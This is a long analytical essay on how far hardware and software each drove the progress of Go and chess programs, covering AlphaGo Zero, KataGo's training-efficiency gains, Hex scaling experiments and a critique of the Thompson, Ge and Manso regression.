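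The two ends of the trend aren't fully comparable. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had already labelled, while AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data by playing games. By the direct count above, playing those games took nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, and updating the network took only about 0.2%. AlphaGo Zero's training run was also unusually large for its time. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that Meena, a later Google chatbot, took slightly less computation to train.

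### AlphaZero's 8-fold saving

Software progress in training can be measured by comparing how much training compute an older and a newer program needed to reach the same strength. This method doesn't require dividing Elo points between hardware and software.

Hernandez and Brown did this for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, a more general successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. They estimated that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute to match AlphaGo Zero about a year later. AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's strength after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

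4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9.

They warn that the implied doubling of efficiency every four months reflects one research group's progress over a short period and shouldn't be read as a long-term trend.

A bigger problem is that "AlphaGo Zero" could mean the program from the 3-day run or the one from the 40-day run. The factor of 4.4 must refer to the 40-day run, because 1,860 petaflop/s-days is far too much for the 3-day run. But the 3-day version would be the more natural opponent, because its network was the same size as AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero matched only that version, the saving mostly disappears. The 3-day run used about 155 petaflop/s-days, a twelfth of the compute of the longer run, and AlphaZero would have needed about 235 to catch up with it. Estimates in TPU time are somewhat more favorable to AlphaZero, at about 23 TPU-years against 52. The 8-fold figure therefore depends on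 which version AlphaZero was compared with, and this needs checking before the figure is used.

### KataGo's 50-fold saving

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, provides much better evidence. Wu trained it from random play on about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Facebook's ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, which is 53 times as much.

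Wu also compared KataGo and ELF in a way that doesn't depend on how well each team used its GPUs. He counted the network evaluations in self-play and weighted each by the size of the network, which also gave a factor of about 50. The count for ELF is approximate, since he had to infer it from the average length of its games.

Equal strength here means that KataGo could beat ELF's final network. The two programs played three 400-game matches on a single V100, one with 1,600 playouts per move for both sides and two with equal time. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points.

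Wu estimated that KataGo used about a tenth of the training compute of Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had trained for several years. The comparison favours Leela Zero in some ways, because its final network was twice as deep and both programs were rated at the same number of search steps. But bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training.

Wu then ran shorter training runs of about two days, each with one improvement removed:

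| Removed | Elo after two days | Extra training needed | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00× | – |
| Varying the search effort between moves | 1,242 | 1.37× | 192 |
| Forced exploration, filtered out of the training targets | 1,276 | 1.25× | 165 |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60× | 260 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× | 196 |
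| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1,139 | 1.65× | 263 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55× | 255 |

Predicting who will own each point helps because a win or a loss is only one piece of information per game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the errors in its ownership predictions identify that corner, which the result alone can't do.

The six factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that longer runs would have shown larger effects, since several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the tests ended. He attributes part of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. KataGo's history suggests that these matter a lot. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the 19-day run overtook an earlier week-long run in barely three days, on slightly less hardware,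 after major bug fixes and minor optimisations. Some of the 50-fold saving may therefore reflect inefficiency in ELF rather than new ideas.

The last column, calculated from Wu's figures, gives the points gained per doubling of training compute in Go itself. For instance, the program was 87 points weaker without the varied search effort, and the full program had reached that lower rating with 1.37 times less training. The full program therefore gained 87 points from 0.45 doublings of training, or 192 per doubling. These returns come from the first two days of training, when a program improves quickly. KataGo also moved to larger networks as it trained, so part of each gain came from more computation per playout during the test games.

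#### KataGo since 2019

Later KataGo networks are much stronger, but they also had far more training. They took over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), 29 times the 513 GPU-days of the 2019 run. In May 2024 the KataGo project released a larger, slower type of network that it expected to beat the previous type given equal thinking time. Neither source gives a new measurement of training efficiency at equal strength.

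Eric Jang, formerly a robotics researcher at Google, rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of AI coding tools. In *AutoGo* (2026), he reports that his best model wins 77% of its games against a current KataGo network, a lead of 210 Elo points. The project's description doesn't give the search settings or the total training compute behind this result. In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), he estimated that KataGo's compute saving was 40-fold and said that a few thousand dollars of rented compute could now do what had cost DeepMind millions.

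If "a few thousand" means $3,000, the cost fell 1,000-fold in about eight and a half years, starting from the $3 million three-day run. Carey used a range of 4 to 12 years for the cost of computation to fall tenfold. At those rates, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of between 5 and 130, leaving a factor of between 8 and 200 for software. The software range is too wide to establish much, and "strong" is a loose standard, but the range is consistent with a 50-fold saving from software.

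### Trading training for search in Hex

AlphaGo Zero needed fewer chips to play partly because it had trained for much longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well training compute and compute used during play can substitute for each other. It used Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

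Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies of each at different stages of training. Each pair of copies played 1,024 games. The strongest copies played about as well as MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Below that level, ten times as much training compute added 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling.

He then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and had them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the playing compute. For example, a program that searches 450 positions per move would need to search only 30 with 10 times the training compute, and only 2 with 100 times. More training could hardly reduce the search any further, since a program has to evaluate at least one position.

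At the same rate, doubling the training compute makes up for cutting the playing compute by a factor of about 2.3 (15^0.301). Cutting the playing hardware 12-fold, as DeepMind did between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, would take about 8 times (12^0.85) as much training compute to maintain the same strength.

Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute during play than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up.

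Using more compute for training and less for play reduces the total only if the program plays enough games. At 5 seconds per move on 4 TPUs, a program that makes 100 moves uses 0.56 TPU-hours per game. By the cost estimate above, the 40-day training run took about 5.4 million TPU-hours, as much as nearly 10 million such games. AlphaGo Fan's training took as much compute as about 30,000 games on a single machine. DeepMind's programs played far fewer than 10 million games after training, so total computation rose greatly even though the programs needed less hardware to play.

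The trade-off between training compute and search may be quite different in Go. A 9×9 Hex board has 81 cells, compared with 361 points on a Go board, and Jones's networks were small enough to reach perfect play in under three hours on one GPU. No Go program is known to be near perfect play. Jones found the same gain of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute across the board sizes he tested, which is a modest reason to expect something similar in larger games, but he measured the trade-off with search only on the 9×9 board.

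### The split with training included

To include training when dividing the progress from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero between hardware and software, we need an estimate of AlphaGo Fan's training compute. Training its networks took about 1,450 GPU-days. OpenAI puts GPUs of that period at 5 to 10 trillion operations per second and usually assumes that a program uses a third of the rated speed, which gives 2.4 to 4.8 petaflop/s-days. The self-play games for the value network add less than half a petaflop/s-day, because each move took only one evaluation.

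AlphaGo Zero's training compute of 1,860 petaflop/s-days is therefore roughly 400 to 800 times the figure from two years earlier, or about nine doublings. Moore's law accounts for one of these doublings, and the rest came from specialised chips and from using many more of them. An estimate that counts only playing compute, such as the 2022 regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso, omits this increase.

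The rating rose by 2,041 points between the two programs, so

hardware share = 9 × Elo per doubling of training compute / 2,041.

| Elo per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Hardware share | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Assumed, for training with poor returns | 22% | 78% |
| 100 | Assumed, for training with moderate returns | 44% | 56% |
| 150 | Jones's Hex programs | 66% | 34% |
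| 200 | KataGo's first two days, roughly | 88% | 12% |

These shares treat playing hardware as unchanged, because no conversion between AlphaGo Fan's GPUs and AlphaGo Zero's TPUs has been published. If AlphaGo Zero had less playing compute, as seems likely, the hardware shares are somewhat too high. The returns in the last two rows are probably also too high for a 40-day run, since a program gains more from a doubling early in training than late. A hardware share of around half is a reasonable guess, though anything from a fifth to two thirds is defensible, and that whole range is very different from a negative share.

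The test of network designs suggests a larger share for software. If the new design alone was worth 1,200 points, software's share was at least 59%, so hardware's share could not have been 66%. The estimates probably conflict because the gains from hardware and software overlap, since a better network can learn more from the same games.

AlphaGo Zero also used some of its compute to replace human games. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or a third of the 3-day run. Replacing the human games therefore took at most 50 to 100 petaflop/s-days of self-play. That is a small part of the compute used in the 40-day run, but at least ten times the compute used to train AlphaGo Fan.

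AlphaGo Zero's method may not have saved any training compute at equal strength. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, having used about 80 to 160 petaflop/s-days. Hernandez and Brown did not have enough information to estimate AlphaGo Lee's training compute. It must have exceeded AlphaGo Fan's 2.4 to 4.8 petaflop/s-days, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee over several months, with larger networks and several rounds of self-play. But AlphaGo Lee would have needed at least 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo Fan for AlphaGo Zero's method to have saved any.

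## The 2022 regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso

Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for a pattern across many Go programs, whereas the estimates for AlphaGo and its successors rest on a few programs from well-funded teams. They collected 104 observations of Go programs since 1990, each with the program's rating and the speed of its machine, and fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power, with an R-squared of 0.49. Programs with ten times the computing power were rated 246 Elo points higher on average, or 74 points per doubling.

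The study also covers chess, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. According to its abstract, computing power "explains 49%-94% of the performance improvements in these domains", and Go is at the bottom of that range. The 49% is an R-squared rather than a share of progress, so its similarity to Grace's "around half" doesn't mean the two estimates agree.

### Where the ratings and speeds came from

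Manso was in charge of the chess and Go data and describes them in more detail in a 2021 undergraduate thesis with the same title as the paper. The thesis contains an earlier run of the Go regression, with a slope of 244 points and an R-squared of 0.48. The standard error of the slope was 25 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 194 to 293. The true uncertainty is larger because the interval treats successive versions of the same program as independent.

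Most of the results come from Wedd's match records. Manso filled gaps from tournament reports, forums and correspondence with developers, but found very little hardware data for programs before 1990. Wedd warns that the human opponents' ranks come from national and server systems that differ considerably.

Few of the programs had Elo ratings, so Manso worked out a rank for each from its opponent's rank and the handicap. The ranks are numbered upwards so that 6 dan is 36, which makes 1 dan 31 and 1 kyu 30. Against an amateur,

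program's rank = opponent's rank − handicap stones.

When the opponent is a professional, four professional grades count as one stone. For example, Myungwan Kim, the 8-dan professional who gave MoGo nine stones in 2008, counts as 36 + 8/4 = 38. MoGo's rank is then 38 − 9 = 29, or 2 kyu. Wedd's conversion puts MoGo about one stone higher, because it counts three professional grades as one stone and a nine-stone handicap as eight and a half stones.

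As printed, the formula has no term for who won. Handtalk's 1997 match win at 11 stones, against trainees of about 6 dan, gives a rank of 25, or 6 kyu. Over the next three years, programs lost all nine games at 9 stones. If the trainees were equally strong, the formula ranks those programs at 4 kyu, two stones stronger than Handtalk. Such errors would be small if organisers always set the handicap to make the game close, but they often didn't. In 1998, Martin Müller beat The Many Faces of Go with a 29-stone handicap in the program's favour, which puts the program at 25 kyu. Its match for the Ing prize three months later puts it at about 4 kyu. Manso mentions a 29-stone handicap from 1998, so this game may well be in the data.

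Manso then converted the ranks to European ratings. In the European Go Database, an average 1 dan is rated 2,100 and a 9-dan professional 2,940, with 100 points per amateur grade and 30 per professional grade. A slope of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power is therefore about two and a half amateur grades, or three quarters of a grade per doubling. For programs at the level of a 9-dan professional, Manso used their developers' published Elo ratings, where available.

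Computing power is the peak speed of the machine in floating-point operations per second. For ordinary processors, Manso multiplied the number of cores by the clock speed and by the number of 32-bit operations that a core can do per cycle. The speeds of GPUs and TPUs came from their specifications, and the total is the sum of all the chips. (The thesis's formula for the total multiplies the three kinds of chip together, which would give zero for any program without a TPU. The text describes a sum, so this is presumably a misprint.)

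By this measure, computing power grew 95% a year from 1990, an annual increase of 0.29 in its base-10 logarithm. The programs' ratings rose by an average of 84 points a year from the 1970s.

### What an R-squared of 0.49 means

An R-squared compares two sets of errors. The first comes from guessing the average rating for every program, and the second from guessing the rating that the line gives for the program's computing power:

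R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared errors around the average).

The thesis's figures imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 555 points and that the typical error around the regression line was 402 points. Since (402/555)² is 0.52, the R-squared is 0.48. Knowing a program's computing power therefore reduces the typical error in predicting its rating by only 28%, and the remaining error is equivalent to four amateur grades.

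All of this concerns differences between programs and doesn't show how much of the rise over time came from hardware. If better algorithms caused all the improvement, so that every program's rating depended only on the year, and machines also got faster at a perfectly steady rate, the R-squared would be 100% even though hardware had contributed nothing. If hardware caused all the improvement but each rating came from a single game against an opponent of uncertain rank, the R-squared could easily be 49%, and better records of the same games would raise it.

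A few unusual programs also have a large effect on the regression. Manso took the ratings of some programs from their developers, including AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185. On the thesis's line, that rating corresponds to about 10²⁴ operations per second, a million times the speed of the first exascale supercomputers. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs. With a generous estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the four together, the line predicts a rating of 2,977, about 2,200 points too low. On that estimate, AlphaGo Zero alone would account for about 30% of the squared error around the line.

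### Other shares from the same data

A share of growth needs a growth rate. Multiplying the slope by the yearly growth in computing power gives

246 × 0.29 ≈ 71 points a year,

which is 85% of the 84-point trend. Thompson and colleagues do not make this calculation, which combines three of their results, and the periods don't match. The growth in computing power starts in 1990 and the trend in ratings starts in the 1970s. If programs gained 100 points a year after 1990, the share would be 71%.

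The paper also reports a regression on first differences, which replaces each observation with the change from the one before. The slope falls slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase, but the R-squared falls by half, to 0.24. A third version takes the logarithm of the rating as well as of computing power and has an R-squared of 0.63.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| R-squared, rating on log of computing power | 49% |
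| R-squared, both in logs | 63% |
| R-squared, first differences | 24% |
| 246-point slope × compute growth, as a share of the trend | 85% |
| 209-point slope × compute growth, as a share of the trend | 72% |
| 246-point slope × doubling every two years, as a share of the trend | 44% |

Noise makes up more of the variation in first differences than in the ratings themselves, because each change combines the errors of two ratings. If a rating has a typical error of 200 points, the difference between two ratings has a typical error of 283, while the real change from one observation to the next is often small. The low R-squared for first differences therefore does not show that hardware mattered less than the main regression suggests.

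The slope in first differences is more informative. Two quantities that both rise steadily will be correlated even if they are unrelated, and differencing removes most of that effect. The slope stays above 200, which is the best evidence in the paper that the relation is more than two parallel trends. But the observations are mostly of different programs, and a new program often had a better algorithm as well as more powerful hardware. The jump in strength from the two-core laptops of November 2014 to the distributed AlphaGo of October 2015 is an extreme case, and differencing would credit all of it to computing power.

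The 63% comes from a model that economists use for production, in which output is proportional to some power of each input. The figure is hard to interpret here because the zero of a rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would change the logarithms and the fit, but nothing about the games. The model's R-squared is also a share of the variation in the logarithm of the rating, so 63% and 49% are fractions of different quantities.

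In the thesis, the same kind of regression has an R-squared of 0.77 and appears to use the wrong variable. Its constant of 1.51 implies a rating of 10^1.51, or 32, for a program with a billion operations per second. This makes no sense as an Elo rating, but 32 is 2 dan on Manso's numbered scale of ranks.

Thompson and colleagues emphasise that linear gains in performance took exponential increases in computing power, whereas economic theory usually assumes a power law. For Go, the contrast arises partly because Elo ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. If the 246 points were ordinary Elo points, ten times the computing power would multiply the odds by 10^(246/400), or about 4. The odds would then follow a power law, in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.6.

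The last row of the table separates the effect of better chips from that of bigger machines. Computing power in the data doubled about once a year, twice as fast as under Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years. If hardware had only kept pace with Moore's law, the regression line would have predicted a gain of 37 points a year. So even if the slope is the true effect of hardware, better chips explain less than half of the trend, and the rest of hardware's 85% came from using more or larger chips.

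### Algorithms that improved alongside computing power

The regression has no term for the year. If algorithms improved while machines got faster, the estimated effect of computing power includes the effect of better algorithms. The size of this error depends on how strongly date and computing power are correlated. In the thesis's data the correlation is strong, with an R-squared of 0.74.

One can estimate what including the year would do. The growth rate of 0.29 and the R-squared of 0.74 imply that a program with ten times the computing power of another was 0.74/0.29 = 2.55 years newer on average. Let c be the gain from ten times the computing power in a given year, and g the yearly gain on fixed hardware. The slope of 246 then combines tenfold computing power with 2.55 years of better algorithms, while the yearly trend combines 0.29 of a tenfold increase with one year of them:

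246 = c + 2.55g
84 = 0.29c + g.

The solution is c = 122 and g = 49, so computing power contributes 35 of the 84 points a year, or 42%. This is half the share given by the simple multiplication.

The result is very sensitive to the trend in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues give no separate figure for the years since 1990.

| Trend since 1990, points a year | Gain from ten times the computing power | Computing power's share |
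|---|---|---|
| 75 | 210 | 81% |
| 80 | 161 | 58% |
| 84 | 122 | 42% |
| 90 | 63 | 20% |

Changing one unpublished number by 15 points moves the hardware share from 81% to 20%. The 209-point slope from first differences would fit a trend of about 75 points a year. These calculations use rounded figures, and the 0.74 comes from a slightly larger set of 109 programs, so none of the rows is a usable estimate. But they show that the published results are consistent with either a large or a small hardware share.

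Thompson and colleagues concede that their measure of computing power's contribution includes the changes to algorithms needed to harness it. A note in the thesis gives the example of a less efficient algorithm that does better once it has enough computing power. In MIT News' *Q&A* (2022), Thompson likewise said that people keep redesigning their algorithms to use the extra power of faster machines, rather than simply running old programs on them.

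This is a reasonable way to define the contribution of computing power, and Monte Carlo tree search fits it well. But the regression's estimate for computing power also includes improvements that did not depend on faster machines. MoGo's better playouts added roughly 270 points against GNU Go at a fixed number of playouts. Such a change raises the line's slope if it arrives in the same years as faster machines.

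#### Why a term for the year might not be enough

Some later work on language models, such as a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Thompson and colleagues, did include the year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this leaves a second source of error, because developers in the same year have algorithms of different quality and choose how much computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A regression that includes only the year attributes the effects of these differences in quality to whatever variables they are correlated with.

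Whitfill tested the size of the effect with simulated data in which algorithms improved by 45% a year. The regression estimated progress of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the hidden quality of the algorithms and the amount of training data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much the developers differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too literally.

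In Go, the correlation between computing power and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. AlphaGo had the best algorithm of 2015 and by far the largest machine, so the regression would attribute some of its software's contribution to computing power. AlphaGo Zero had a better algorithm and needed only four TPUs, which would make computing power seem less important than it was. The gains from new algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that large developers of language models gained much more from them than small ones did, in which case no single yearly rate applies to all developers.

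Whitfill recommends experiments that vary computation while holding the algorithm fixed. Such experiments exist for Go, and they mostly show a smaller effect than the regression does. The regression's slope is 0.74 stones per doubling of computation, while Pachi gained about 0.27 stones per doubling and The Many Faces of Go about 0.39 in games against humans on KGS. If those two programs were typical, computing power itself would account for 36% to 53% of the slope, and for 31% to 45% of the trend in ratings.

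The neural version of Crazy Stone is an exception. It was about three ranks stronger on a PC than on a phone a tenth as fast, or nearly 0.9 stones per doubling of speed. The regression therefore probably exaggerates hardware's effect mainly for programs that predate the use of neural networks.

### Ratings, processors and training

The regression uses European ratings for weaker programs and the developers' ordinary Elo ratings for the strongest ones. The gap between 1 dan and 5 dan is 400 points on the European scale, but about 750 Elo points when calculated from the European formula's win probabilities. The same improvement therefore adds nearly twice as many points if the rating comes from DeepMind.

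The two scales also give different ratings for the same level of play. DeepMind's scale is anchored to Fan Hui at 2,908, but he was a 2-dan professional, a grade the European scale puts at 2,730. The programs with developers' ratings mostly ran on large machines, so mixing the scales probably makes the slope too steep.

It may also have removed some strong programs from the data. Thompson, Ge and Manso had ranks and computing power for 109 programs but used only 104 in the main regression, probably because five programs at the top professional level had no published Elo rating.

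Peak speed is a poor measure of how much computation a Go program gets from a machine. Tree search and playouts consist largely of looking up positions, comparing them and branching, and a processor's floating-point units do little of this work. When manufacturers doubled the number of floating-point operations per cycle, the machine's speed in this dataset doubled, but playouts didn't become twice as fast. GPUs raise a machine's peak speed further, although most programs before 2015 couldn't use them. The first TPUs, which AlphaGo Lee used, did their main work with 8-bit integers, so their speed has no exact equivalent in 32-bit operations.

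Adding up processors also ignores the losses from running a search on many machines. In 2008 MoGo had 400 times as many cores as Crazy Stone, so at equal speed per core the line predicts a lead of 640 points, or more than six stones, but their handicap games against professionals put them at nearly the same level.

Random errors in measured computing power make the slope too shallow, and so does counting operations the programs could not use. The mixed rating scale and the missing term for the year probably make it too steep.

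The data also leave out the computing power used in training. AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee. If the chips were alike, the regression line predicts that AlphaGo Zero was 265 points weaker, but it was 1,446 points stronger. The regression can only treat this gap as unexplained variation, although much of it came from training. Including training would probably attribute more of the recent progress to computing power, but it would make little difference for programs before 2015.

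### The arguments for causation

Thompson and colleagues describe their results in causal terms but recognise that two rising series alone don't justify this. They offer two arguments from outside the data for the causal interpretation.

The first is that researchers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves performance. Both experiments that Thompson, Ge and Manso cite are about weather. The American weather agency NOAA, for instance, runs a forecast for longer than it could in daily use to see how much more accurate it becomes, and the result helps decide whether the agency gets a faster computer. Thompson told MIT News that the team could "partially" answer whether the relationship was causal or only a correlation, and again gave examples from weather forecasting.

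For Go, the tests of Pachi, MoGo and AlphaGo would have been better evidence for the argument. They show that more computing power can make a program stronger. But they also measure by how much, so the regression's slope is no longer the best estimate of the effect. The tests suggest that, for Monte Carlo programs playing humans, the slope is about twice as steep as it should be.

The second argument is what economists call revealed preference. The owners of these systems spent more and more on computing power, in some cases millions of dollars. If more computing power had not improved performance, they would have bought newer machines only when those cost the same or less.

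This is persuasive for AlphaGo and for the supercomputers that ran MoGo, but less so for the hobbyists and small companies behind most of the other programs. Their machines got faster mainly because all computers did, and they kept getting faster from 2000 to 2006, when extra speed apparently did little for Go programs.

Spending on machines also shows only that buyers expected some benefit. It doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the machines. The same companies paid large teams of programmers, and by the same reasoning those salaries are evidence that software mattered.

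### What further gains would cost

The paper's main economic conclusion is that progress becomes expensive if chips stop getting cheaper. At the fitted slope, 100 more points take 2.5 times the computing power. To keep gaining 84 points a year through hardware alone, a program would need 2.2 times as much computing power every year. Spending on hardware would then have to rise by 55% a year if the price of computation halves every two years, and by about 120% a year if the price stops falling.

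These figures hold only if algorithms improve no faster than they did in the data. KataGo's 50-fold reduction in training compute shows that compute requirements can fall quickly without better chips, though the regression covers compute used in play, not training.

One of the paper's own cost figures for Go, a drop of "117% per year", must be wrong, because a cost can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that a dollar bought 117% more each year, the price fell by 54% a year. If it is a continuous rate, the price fell by 69% a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso may also have mistaken a growth rate for a fall, since the number is close to the 120% a year by which computing power would have to grow to produce the whole trend.

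### Errors in the paper and later versions

The paper gives two figures for the total growth in Go programs' computing power, a hundred billion-fold and 390 million-fold. At 95% growth a year, a 390 million-fold increase takes about 30 years, roughly the period of the data, while a hundred billion-fold increase takes 38. The smaller figure therefore fits the trend. The larger one may compare the slowest machine in the data with the fastest. On the fitted line, the difference between the two figures corresponds to nearly 600 points.

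There is also a mistake in the F statistic, which tests whether a slope differs from zero. The paper gives 218 for both chess and Go. With 104 observations and an R-squared of 0.49, the Go figure should be

0.49 / 0.51 × 102 = 98.

The thesis gives 94.6 for Go and 218.9 for chess, so someone probably copied the chess figure into the Go column. This doesn't affect the slope or the R-squared, and an F of 98 is still very strong evidence that the slope isn't zero.

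Thompson and colleagues posted the paper in June 2022 and do not appear to have published a revised version. An MIT listing from January 2023 has a different abstract, which doesn't include the range of 49% to 94%. But that abstract's wording matches the 2021 thesis, so it probably comes from an earlier draft. The research group's own page still had the 2022 abstract in June 2026.

The paper also cites an unpublished manuscript by Manso and Thompson on Go and progress in algorithms, which might address the missing term for the year. Thompson's group, MIT FutureTech, did not list the manuscript among its publications in May 2026. Manso wrote in 2021 that the chess and Go data were in a private repository and would become public soon after the thesis. Anyone with the data could add the year to the regression in a few minutes.

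## Dividing credit when software and hardware need each other

Even perfect measurements would not always give a single hardware share. Suppose researchers ran an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine and got these invented ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| New program | 1,300 | 2,000 |

Hardware's share of the 1,000-point gain can correctly be calculated as either 10% or 70%, depending on which change comes first. The new machine adds 100 points if it comes before the new program and 700 if it comes after, and the program adds the rest.

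The new machine alone adds 100 points, and the new program alone adds 300. The remaining 600 points appear only when the two are used together. Averaging over the two orders of upgrading gives hardware 40% of the credit, the same as splitting the 600 points evenly. This is the Shapley value, a rule economists use to divide the proceeds of joint work. It has some attractive properties, such as treating the contributors alike, but choosing it is a convention that no evidence about Go or computers establishes.

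If the new program had scored 1,400 on the new machine, the gains would add up, and hardware's share would be 25% whichever change was counted first. The residual method assumes that gains add up in this way. Much of the disagreement between the three AlphaGo baselines comes from counting the changes in different orders.

Assigning credit in historical order doesn't remove the problem either. If machines got faster for years while programs could not use the speed, hardware gets almost no credit for those years. The first program that can use the speed then gets credit for all of it at once, which is roughly what happened in Go in 2006.

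### Old and new chess programs on old and new machines

The most direct tests are in chess, where some old programs still run and one rating list goes back to 1984. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good comparison. He wanted to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

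The proposal had two parts:

- Run the old program on its own hardware, and find how little computation the new program needs to beat it.
- Run the new program on its own hardware, and find how much computation the old program needs to beat it.

A comparison at the old level of play measures how much software improved at the task its programmers faced, while a comparison at the new level also includes the benefit of adapting software to bigger machines.

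*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, limited how many positions the modern chess program Stockfish 8 could search. At the speed of a 486 computer from 1994, Stockfish still played at Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used Stockfish's measured speed on old PCs instead of general processor ratings, and moved the date when hardware was fast enough from 1994 to 1997. PC programs did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly a decade of hardware.

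Christiano used these results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, and Scott Alexander quotes the conclusions in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner if it had modern software, or well over 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware. These savings equal about 5.6 doublings from software and at least 10 from hardware, so hardware accounts for at least 64% of the doublings.

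At the 2015 level of play, almost all the credit goes to software instead, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

Diminishing returns are part of the reason. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points when its computation was halved from 17.5 million positions per move, but 335 when it was halved from 8,500 to 4,300. An old program can stop gaining much from faster machines long before it reaches modern strength.

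Hippke later ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, according to a comment on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put its rating at 2,689, 941 points below Stockfish's. It had been rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, so the new machine added 274 points. This is 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine.

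These figures and the Stockfish 8 results make a table like the invented one, but with real data. Each column is a different amount of computation per move, measured in positions searched.

| | 90,000 positions | 17.5 million positions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 |

Hardware's share is 31% if the machine changes first and 49% if the program does. The order matters less than in the invented example, but the table depends heavily on Hippke's figure of 90,000 positions for the old Pentium. By Hippke's own benchmarks, a Pentium of that speed running Stockfish could search about 7,400 positions a second, or 1.3 million per move at a normal tournament pace of three minutes per move.

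If Rebel's old rating comes from games at that pace, the new machine supplied only 13 times as much computation, not 200 times. Stockfish 8 would then have been rated about 3,215 on the old machine, and hardware's share would be 31% or 10%. Hippke thought 200 times the computation added so few points because of diminishing returns. A 13-fold increase, at 74 points per doubling, would explain the small gain just as well.

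The main experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* covers only eight years and is easier to interpret. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became 8 times faster over that period, and the extra speed gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. That is half the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests. Those tests match versions of Stockfish against each other, and self-play inflates ratings in chess as it does in Go.

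Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer, because the old program closes less of the gap over longer periods. In these tests, hardware's share was about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25.

Applying the chess percentages to Go is risky. A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that chess is unusual because its programs improved through a slow accumulation of small tricks. Go programs improved suddenly at least twice, with tree search and then with neural networks. In a similar test, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider studied programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. They compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with modern programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

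### What a comparison in Go would look like

None of the published estimates for Go is based on a full comparison of old and new software on both old and new hardware. The ratings for Zen come closest, lacking only a rating for the old version on a machine with a GPU. That version could not use a GPU, so it would presumably have been no stronger on such a machine. Hardware's share of the improvement is therefore zero if the GPU is added before the new software and 32% if it is added after.

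For a longer period, the best available substitute is a rough calculation. It can compare GNU Go, which was rated 431 in DeepMind's tournament and is about as strong as Handtalk was in 1997, with AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network picked each move after a single evaluation. One evaluation takes about 33 billion operations. A common PC of 1997 had a 300 MHz processor, so at one operation per cycle it would have needed just under two minutes per evaluation. In practice it would have taken several times longer, and the network's roughly 46 million weights might not have fitted in memory. But a 1997 PC could probably have run a very strong Go program, though slowly, if someone had supplied the finished network.

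If the old program gained nothing from a faster machine, changing the machine first gives hardware none of the credit. Changing the program first gives hardware 45%, because the new machine then adds the 2,130 points that come from search.

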